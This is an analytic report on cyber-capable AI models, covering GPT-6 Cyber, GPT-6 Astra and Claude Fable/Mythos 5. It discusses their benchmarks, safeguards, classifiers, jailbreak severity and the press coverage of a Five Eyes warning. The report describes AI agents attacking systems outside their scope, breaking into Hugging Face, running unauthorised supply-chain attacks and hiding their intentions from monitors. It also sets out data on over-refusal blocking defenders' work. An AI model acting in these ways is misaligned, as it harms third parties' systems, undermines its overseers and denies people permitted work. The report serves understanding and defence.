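The comparison is clearer for GPT-6 Cyber because OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both standard and relaxed safeguards. The results with relaxed safeguards show roughly what the general model can do when it doesn't refuse.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra, standard safeguards | GPT-6 Astra, relaxed safeguards | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: exploits for known flaws | 0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
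| ExploitBench, OpenAI's own version: exploits for browser flaws | 0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| SRE-Bench: reverse engineering of compiled programs | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Finding flaws in web applications without their source code | 0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| RemoteExploitBench: attacks over a network | 0% | 0% | 94.7% |

On the first four tests, relaxing the general model's safeguards raised its scores by 25 to 42 points, and special training added another three to eight. OpenAI also advertised that GPT-6 Cyber scored 51% higher on ExploitGym than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which scored 32.1%. Park points out that GPT-6 Astra beat the older cyber model by about ten points without special security training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the newer general model.

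The last row shows that a refusal can look like a lack of skill. In RemoteExploitBench, a model must use known flaws to attack applications, such as the database PostgreSQL, over a network in a controlled environment. GPT-6 Astra refused every task, even with relaxed safeguards, so its score of zero doesn't show whether it could have succeeded. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies that the test had about 19. A reader who saw only the two scores would think that special training had created the ability.

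Irregular, an outside security-testing company, found even less difference in skill. It gave both models 288 challenges built on real software and hardware, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96 while GPT-6 Cyber solved 90. According to Riley, Irregular judged the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Riley adds that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. The extra training also seems to have done little harm to other skills, since the two scored within half a point of each other on a test of ordinary software engineering.

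Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to build exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. The total was more than five times that of a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older general model, so the increase reflects a better underlying model as well as special training, and perhaps a larger effort.

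Shao's article explains that OpenAI trains its cyber models both to improve their skill and to reduce their refusals. Test scores suggest that GPT-6 Cyber differs from the general model, GPT-6 Astra, mainly in how much it refuses. But a reader could easily infer from the article's opening that the general model is safer because it is less skilled. The opening reports that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, and then that OpenAI is restricting GPT-6 Cyber because of the danger in the wrong hands.

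### Keeping a willing model within its limits

A model that rarely refuses requests needs some other limit on what it does. Penetration testers agree with their client in advance which machines they may attack, and an agent that attacks machines outside that list could damage someone else's system. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while working on an assigned task, though OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

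OpenAI then built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives a model a hard target surrounded by other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of these other services counts as a violation. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and OpenAI observed no violations once it added the instructions.

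OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents staying within scope as one of the new model's main purposes. The improvement is large, but special training may not explain all of it, since Park reports that GPT-6 Astra had no violations on the same test. The figures include no result for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they do not show that making GPT-5.6-Cyber more permissive had made it careless. They do show that a model can become more willing to attack an authorised target and less likely to attack anything else.

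### When a specialised model beats a larger one

OpenAI adds security training to models that are already among the most capable. Smaller models have more room to improve, and researchers have found that security training can make them as good as much larger ones at some tasks.

Foundation-Sec-8B, from the networking company Cisco, is an example of training on text. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* how they took a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and trained it further on a large collection of writing about security. Cisco reports that the resulting model matched descriptions of flaws to the underlying type of programming mistake in 75% of cases, compared with 66% for the original model and 73% for a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions about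 security threats, the specialised model scored 67% and the larger model 68%.

These tests measure knowledge and classification. A security team could use such a model to sort thousands of reports cheaply, but the scores do not show that it can break into a computer system.

Other researchers trained models on records of attacks, which are harder to collect than ordinary text. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn published accounts of how people had solved capture-the-flag exercises into imagined sessions of commands and computer replies, without running the exercises. Training on these sessions raised models' scores on three collections of capture-the-flag tasks by up to 13.1 percentage points. The best model, with 32 billion weights, roughly matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

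The same researchers then built CTF-Dojo, a set of 658 exercises that a model can attempt. They trained models on 486 successful sessions, which raised scores by up to 11.6 points. Their best model, again with 32 billion weights, solved 31.9% of the test tasks on the first attempt. So few examples were enough, probably because the models already knew a good deal about programming and security and needed practice applying that knowledge.

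Specialisation therefore seems worthwhile when the task is narrow, good training examples exist, and the larger competing model is not among the best of its day. The Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo models were trained and tested on the same type of exercise, so they may do less well on real networks.

The advantage can also be short-lived. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November. This 49-point rise is much larger than Cyber-Zero's 13 points, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ.

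Newer general-purpose models have overtaken OpenAI's specialised ones just as quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, a month after GPT-5.6-Cyber, and was better at building exploits when its safeguards were relaxed. OpenAI had predicted something like this in April, when it wrote that future models would "rapidly exceed even the best purpose-built models of today".

### What refusals cost defenders

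If special training adds only a little skill, defenders want a cyber model mainly because it will do work that general models refuse. Axios reported in August that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Shao gives the example of researchers who attack a server to learn how much damage a flaw would allow. Restrictions meant to stop criminals can also keep these researchers from using a general model for this.

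Refusals can put honest users at a disadvantage. A tester who wants an exploit has no reason to hide the purpose, but a plain request is the most likely to be refused. Attackers can disguise their purpose, as the group that used Claude Code for espionage did, or choose a model with weaker safeguards, as most ARTEX users did.

The need for exploits has grown as AI finds more flaws. OpenAI argues that the bottleneck in security has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. It cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Such a small team cannot investigate thousands of reports. Working exploits help it decide which to take seriously and what to repair first. If a model finds flaws but refuses to demonstrate them, people have to write the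 exploits themselves.

Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early customer, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. He thought that fewer refusals helped researchers to "preserve momentum". OpenAI published this testimonial to promote the product, and the testimonial does not separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of a better general model.

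OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Shao reports that the company sees security as an important way to sell more to businesses, and that the research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI security to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's. However, the complaints about refusals do not depend on OpenAI's marketing, and the company's own completion rates support them.

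Vetted access solves the problem only for defenders who already have it when they need it. An organisation that discovers an intruder on its network may have no time to apply. It may also be reluctant to send the evidence to an outside company, because the evidence can include passwords, customers' data and the attacker's code. If it does send the code, a classifier may block the request.

After the July break-in, Hugging Face's responders turned to an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. Running a model this way avoids all of these difficulties, but the organisation has to supply the computing power, the model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, and an intruder can download it too.

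## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra: consumer assistants with restricted hacking ability

OpenAI trained separate versions of its models, with their own names, to do penetration testers' work. Anthropic instead released one model under two names on 9 June 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, and a small group of security professionals and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, to ChatGPT subscribers. Both companies rely on safeguards to keep the public from using most of the hacking ability in Fable 5 and Astra.

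### One model under two names

Mythos 5 replaced Claude Mythos Preview for the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic described it as comparable to the older model or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, but customers needed approval to get Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

In June, a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and Mythos for almost three weeks. The company has since updated them twice, releasing version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards still allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the models' system card, that the only difference between the two is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

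Whether Mythos 5 will help with hacking depends on who is using it. In June, Anthropic planned to offer selected biology researchers a version with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. That version would block requests that the one for Glasswing partners would fulfil.

Some customers can also use Mythos without individual approval. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and tracks the repairs. Anthropic limits the model to this job instead of vetting each customer.

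Test scores are easy to misread when one model has two names. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* has a column of scores for Fable 5.2, but the cybersecurity scores there are labeled "Mythos 5.2". One of them is 89.6% on a test of finding 1,829 previously published flaws. A reader could credit the public product with a result that Anthropic got from the restricted one.

The same table shows how quickly generally available models catch up with restricted ones. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 81.3% on that test with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September, scored 78.3%.

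### Classifiers and the hand-over to Opus 4.8

Anthropic trains the model to decline some dangerous requests and reviews past use for signs of misuse. But Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so trained refusals can't explain much of the difference between them. Most of the difference comes from the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers.

Fable's classifiers screen for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. The cybersecurity classifiers cover exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between its machines. When a classifier detects one of these subjects, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. An innocent user still receives some help, which Anthropic considers much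 better than an outright refusal.

Fable 5.2 sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic presumably chose the older model because it is worse at hacking. Developers who build Fable into their own products have to configure the handover themselves, and a blocked request may go unanswered if they don't.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained all this accurately in June, including that Fable and Mythos were the same model. It also said that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is too reassuring as a general rule, because Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws that researchers had got Fable 5 to find by bypassing its safeguards.

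Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with the hand-over switched off, so the classifiers blocked the model, and it made no progress on any of them. These tests included no attempts to get around the safeguards, so they show what happens when a user asks openly. An outside partner also sent harmful requests, both on their own and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, each request was a single message, and a determined attacker would keep trying over a long conversation.

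### The safety margin and false alarms

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company decides what to block. Some requests are clearly harmful, such as asking for a chain of exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as asking for a search for vulnerabilities, which could serve attack or defence. The classifiers are meant to block both kinds and let harmless requests through, but they make mistakes, and a harmful request can look harmless.

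Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra zone the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes it less likely that a harmful one will. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Even a very accurate filter would produce many false alarms because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, and a filter caught 99% of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a company can't judge a filter by the share of attacks it stops alone.

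At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most people who use Fable probably never ask about security or biology, so the average doesn't show how often the safeguards trigger for those who do. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French programming site Developpez.com, reported security researchers' complaints that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters. At the end of June, Anthropic added another classifier to block a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, and warned that the change would cause more false alarms during ordinary programming.

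The safeguards also affected work unrelated to security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's blog post, reports that many users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside testing company found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published scores for both versions of the model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower because the cybersecurity safeguards had triggered on tasks unrelated to hacking.

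False alarms have since become less of a problem. Pogorelec reports that in early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks is not proof of this, since a more accurate classifier and a more lenient one would both block less. On a test of scientific work at the command line, Anthropic reports a gap of only 0.7 points between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

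The hand-over can also introduce a weakness, because an older model may be easier to fool, even though it can do less damage. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of version 5.1, every successful attack happened while the fallback model was running.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

News reports often say that someone has "jailbroken" a model without explaining what the jailbreak made it do. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreaks by how much they unlock.

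| Kind of jailbreak | What it gets from the model | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Answers inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones | Low, because the answers are unlikely to cause harm |
| Narrow harmful | One specific kind of harmful help | Usually low to moderate, because the attacker needs more than one kind |
| Universal | Harmful help across a whole class of tasks | Highest |

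The wide safety margin gives Anthropic some warning. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers unlocks requests that Anthropic had blocked only as a precaution, and the company can fix the gap before anyone gets further. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. It had an interest in rating them that way, because one of those reports had led to the export order.

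Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Other organisations it hired also failed on long tasks. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems.

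Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. If a lone researcher found one, that would therefore matter less than how long it took and whether Anthropic noticed.

Governments and companies have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that anyone can copy would still score low on added ability if it revealed only flaws that a free model could find.

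Added ability depends on what else is available, so a jailbreak's score would fall if another company released a model that did the same work without a jailbreak. The score makes sense as a measure of the extra danger from one product, but a low score would not mean that the help was harmless.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI assesses its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy from December 2023 that links dangerous abilities to the safeguards they require. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for a model still in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

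A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish when given only a general goal.

Experts tested Astra against a browser and an operating system with strong defences. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that worked when the browser opened a prepared file. The attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer, a step that Anthropic had left out of its Firefox test of Mythos Preview. Astra also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

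OpenAI worried that Astra's perfect score on *ExploitBench* might partly reflect flaws the model had seen in training, so the company built its own version with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found two more flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

In tests by Irregular, the outside testing company, Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated Elite, the highest difficulty. These results are compatible with Astra's Critical rating, since OpenAI's definition requires success against many well-protected systems, not all of them.

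The rating describes what a model can do "with the right tools and access", not what ChatGPT will do for a subscriber. OpenAI then decides separately whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for a release. It decided that Astra's did, after delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen them.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful security requests more reliably. In the company's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers, some of which examine the model's internal activity, and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. It did not publish how often these measures would have stopped the requests Astra failed to refuse.

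An AI agent can also cause damage when its user means no harm, and checking the user's request can't prevent this. OpenAI therefore runs monitors that watch Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. OpenAI found that Astra stays within its permitted limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but is also better at hiding its intentions from monitors when testers tell it to.

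The evidence on Astra's own conduct is mixed. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so a model could do better on one and worse on the other. AISI also investigated an incident during its own testing in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

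### Reduced refusals as a setting

OpenAI offers Astra with standard safeguards for writing secure software, reviewing code, fixing flaws and working out how someone might attack a planned system. Astra scored zero on ExploitGym with these safeguards, which shows that they block much more than attacks on real companies. They still allow some advanced work, such as reverse engineering.

Organisations that OpenAI has reviewed and approved can use the same model with fewer refusals. An administrator gives access to particular employees or projects, and each employee then turns on a Codex setting that is off by default before making a request. Software that uses the model through the API has to include an equivalent setting in its requests.

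The setting doesn't have the same effect on every model. OpenAI's help page from late November lists these combinations, among others:

| User's access | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval, or Daybreak switched off | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue, switched on | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Standard safeguards |
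| Daybreak Red, switched on | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |

An employee with Red access could ask GPT-6 Astra for an exploit, get a refusal, turn on the switch and get the exploit from the same model a minute later. Whether GPT-6 Astra will write an exploit therefore depends on a setting that readers can't tell from the model's name.

The rules became stricter as the models became more capable. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, it expected to give defenders advanced access to Astra first through a small group of testers and then through Blue. By late November, Blue approval alone was no longer enough to get advanced access to Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red, so nearly all independent researchers face the same safeguards on these models as other customers, even after OpenAI has checked their identity.

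Some safeguards remain even with Red. The organisation may test only systems it owns or has permission to test, and it may not pass its access on to customers. OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's checks would interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### The AI Security Institute's test of December 2026

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. It imitates a company network that follows many recommended security practices, and it has no deliberately planted way in, unlike the easier range that Mythos Preview was the first to complete in April. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with the security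 company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. An unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

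Besides trying known attacks, the models formed theories about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

AISI ran these tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards off and warned that the results do not reflect public use. A ChatGPT subscriber who asked for the same attack would face all the standard safeguards. Approved organisations would probably face some obstacles too, since GPT-6 Astra refused OpenAI's network-attack tasks even with relaxed safeguards.

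The simulated network also had no active defenders. In a real company, security staff might notice an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took and disconnect machines or cancel stolen passwords. The models didn't need to avoid detection, so the test doesn't show whether they could. Its results apply best to an organisation that has set up its network well but has nobody watching it.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. This makes the result weaker evidence that the model can break into a network from scratch. The extra access probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although that comparison is fair only if Sol had the same access.

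The cost is still important despite these conditions. Far more people can afford $168 than can afford a team of professional hackers for several days. If the price no longer stops people from using such a model to attack networks, preventing attacks depends more on the safeguards and access rules that AISI had removed for the test.

The press mostly reported the conditions, but the headlines used the most dramatic figure. Constantin's headline says GPT-6.2 Astra won "in five hours", which was the time of its fastest run and about a third of the median. The line below the headline mentions that the safeguards were off. Thesis9 went further and told readers that the result does not show that a user of the public version could hack a real company with it.

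### How much protection the safeguards give

For someone with an ordinary account, Fable and Astra are very different products from their restricted versions. With standard safeguards on, neither made any progress on tests of exploit-building. Attackers also need more than one answer. If a classifier independently had a 10% chance of catching each step, a 30-step attack would have about a 4% chance of escaping notice. The chances are not really independent, because a jailbreak that works once may keep working, but the number of steps helps explain why testers have found long attacks harder to get past Fable's safeguards than short, simple tasks.

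The companies can also detect misuse after it happens. Anthropic normally keeps Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many requests. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with either model. That is encouraging, but Fable had been available for only about two months of the period the report covered, and the report could include only misuse that Anthropic had noticed.

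On the other hand, the public products always have the hacking ability. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed that strict safeguards can fail. Fable and Astra have stronger safeguards, but they are also better at hacking, so a similar jailbreak would give an attacker much more capability. To keep the risk from rising, the safeguards have to improve at least as fast as the models.

Whether the public is "one failure away" from the restricted version depends on the failure. A stranger with a new account has to get past the model's trained refusals, the classifiers and the later checks, and keep doing so throughout an attack. A thief who takes over an approved organisation's account avoids many of these obstacles. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the classifiers and monitoring entirely, and could train away the remaining refusals. Preventing either kind of theft depends on the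 companies' and customers' own security, not on the public chatbot's safeguards.

Anthropic wrote in June that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", in contrast to Mythos 5. This is a fair description of the product while its safeguards work, but it is wrong about the underlying model, which Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. The headline that called Fable 5 a model "without cyber capabilities" did not make that distinction, so its readers would have had no reason to ask how strong the safeguards were.

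The safeguards also apply only to models that a company controls. In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap held for GPT-6 Astra, anyone could download a model of similar ability starting sometime between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview, so the delay could be longer. Until then, restrictions on Fable and Astra give defenders time to find and repair flaws, provided the restrictions don't also prevent them from doing so.

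## The Five Eyes warning and how it was reported

On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI was about to change hacking faster than industry expected. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. In their three-page statement, the agencies wrote about the most advanced AI models in general, but within days some news reports said they had warned of specialised attack models, of a public release, or of AI that could take down governments.

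### What the agencies wrote

The six officials who signed the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' statement *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) include the head of Britain's NCSC and the acting director of CISA, the US cyber defence agency. The US National Security Agency's website carries the same text under the title *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

The warning's main claim is about "frontier AI models". The agencies don't define the term, but it commonly refers to the most capable models of the day. They write that these models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will transform both attack and defence, but give no evidence for this forecast. Most reports quoted the next sentence, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

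The agencies don't specify what will happen within those months. Near the end of the warning, they use similar words to make a more modest point, that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. For example, a company might assume that it has several weeks to install a security update before anyone exploits the flaw.

Much of the statement concerns the present. The agencies describe AI as "already here" and write that adversaries are using it to move faster. They say it lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. They advise leaders to take unnecessary systems offline, install updates sooner, deal with software that its makers no longer support, limit who can access critical systems, and rehearse their response to break-ins. They acknowledge that none of this advice is new. They also want defenders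 to use AI.

The agencies do not mention specialised models or name any company or product. They also do not discuss chatbots, China or the public release of any model. They wrote mainly for company boards and executives, and the word "government" appears only in the names of two of the agencies' parent organisations.

"Frontier AI models" was a sensible term because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the models that had done best in hacking tests that spring, were both general-purpose.

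### Months until what?

News outlets gave different answers to the question the agencies had left open. TechRadar reported in the headline of *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that such models were only months away. Someone who read only the headline would correctly understand that the agencies wanted quick action, but would wrongly conclude that the danger came from a new class of purpose-built models and that nobody had one yet.

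The article doesn't support its headline. It describes "high-end" generative models, gives Mythos Preview as an example, and ends by noting that attackers regularly use models already on the market.

Attackers have little need to wait for a specialised model, because the knowledge used to repair code can also be used to attack it. Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, compares this to medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisoning without also teaching them how to poison. Most ARTEX users that autumn ran cheap general-purpose models, which supported his point. A security manager who took TechRadar's headline literally would have watched for the wrong threat.

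CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* had a more accurate headline, which referred to frontier AI models, but its web address contains the phrase "hacking models", possibly left over from an earlier headline. The article gives "Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak" as examples of frontier models with advanced hacking capabilities. Daybreak is a programme rather than a model. In May, CyberScoop had correctly described it as an initiative with three tiers, two of which used the general-purpose GPT-5.5. A reader of the June article could easily mistake Daybreak for a secret OpenAI hacking model.

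Fable 5 was a poor example too, because its safeguards blocked hacking. The abilities CyberScoop had in mind were available in Mythos 5, the restricted version.

CyberScoop also reported that the agencies expected these abilities to reach the public within the year, although the agencies had written nothing about public availability. The forecast was reasonable, because open models had trailed the leading companies by six to eight months, according to CyberScoop, and the AI Security Institute gave a similar estimate in July. But readers would give the forecast more weight if they thought it came from five countries' intelligence services. CyberScoop did warn readers that the statement cited no secret sources, and it explained that models able to exploit security weaknesses were already available, including older commercial and open-source ones. A careful reader would therefore not have thought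 that the threat was still to come.

In the same article, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said the warning underscored what his committee had heard from industry, that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American AI. He attributed the claim about China to the committee's hearings and briefings, not to the agencies, but his comment still recast a timeline for changes in hacking as one for a race between countries.

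The Guardian's version spread furthest. It reported that AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and businesses were months away. USSC, an Australian think tank, repeats this wording on a page about its own comments to the newspaper. TechRadar credited the Guardian as its source, as did The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. The Decoder's article put the warning more strongly, saying the models would be capable of "taking down governments and businesses". The agencies had made neither prediction. The worst outcome they described was that a breach could escalate into "major operational and financial crises" for organisations that had not prepared.

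Readers of these reports would rightly understand that senior officials were worried, but they would also think the officials had predicted a catastrophe. *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* (Davies, 2026), published by Euronews, described models "wreaking havoc on governments and businesses". CNN's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan) described models capable of launching major attacks that could overwhelm those defences. The CNN headline also presents AI as the attacker, while the agencies wrote about people using it.

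Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* got the timing wrong. Anthropic had reported the espionage campaign run with Claude Code seven months earlier, and the agencies themselves wrote that adversaries were already using AI. A manager who believed the headline might put off work that was overdue.

The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) stayed closer to the text of the warning. Its headline, that AI could outpace cybersecurity norms "in months", nearly matches what the agencies wrote about outdated assumptions.

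Satter's Reuters article, *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*, was the plainest report. It called the statement "light on details" and said it mostly restated core security advice. Readers would correctly conclude that the officials were concerned, had disclosed no new evidence and were recommending familiar remedies. As a concrete sign of the concern, Satter reported that CISA, citing AI, had recently cut the time government officials have to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days.

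Satter gave "Mythos" and "GPT-5.5-Cyber" as examples of the models that worried officials. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber was a purpose-built security model, but readers who saw the two names together would probably think both were.

Schneier thought the statement was more measured than "some of the breathless headlines about it". But he also summarised it as a warning about models' ability to hack into networks autonomously. Models can do this, though the agencies don't mention autonomy. He may have read into a short statement what he already knew about its subject, as reporters can too.

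The agencies' forecast has proved more accurate than the more dramatic versions of it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity ten weeks after the statement, and the NCSC later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents, Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. Those polls would miss most attacks on companies and agencies, and they ended before most of the autumn's attacks.

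### Why such slips happen

Some of the errors arise because headlines have to be short, and the editors who write them may not have studied the source. "Frontier AI models" means little to most people, while "models specialized for cyber attacks" sounds like a helpful explanation. The Guardian's wording shows what happens when outlets paraphrase each other's reports. A small change of emphasis in one report can become a different claim in the next.

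"Chatbot" is also convenient for reporters because it is the word their audience is most likely to recognise. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots or a chatbot brand, 8% named robots and science fiction, and only 6% named generative AI or large language models.

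The habit can also mislead writers. TechRadar's article compares the caution over Mythos Preview with OpenAI's handling of "ChatGPT 2.0". This is presumably GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT existed.

The companies' product names make mistakes more likely. "Claude" is the name of both an app and a family of models. "Daybreak" covers even more. In June, OpenAI used the name for an announcement that included a programme for security companies, the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Patch the Planet, a project with the security company Trail of Bits. The announcement came on the same day as the Five Eyes statement, so reporters looking for an example of what the agencies meant had a new model with "Cyber" in its name. This may have encouraged the idea that the warning was about specialised models.

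Reporters add to the confusion when they attach a familiar product name to test scores obtained with safeguards off. CyberScoop's mention of Fable 5 also adds to it, although CyberScoop cites no score.

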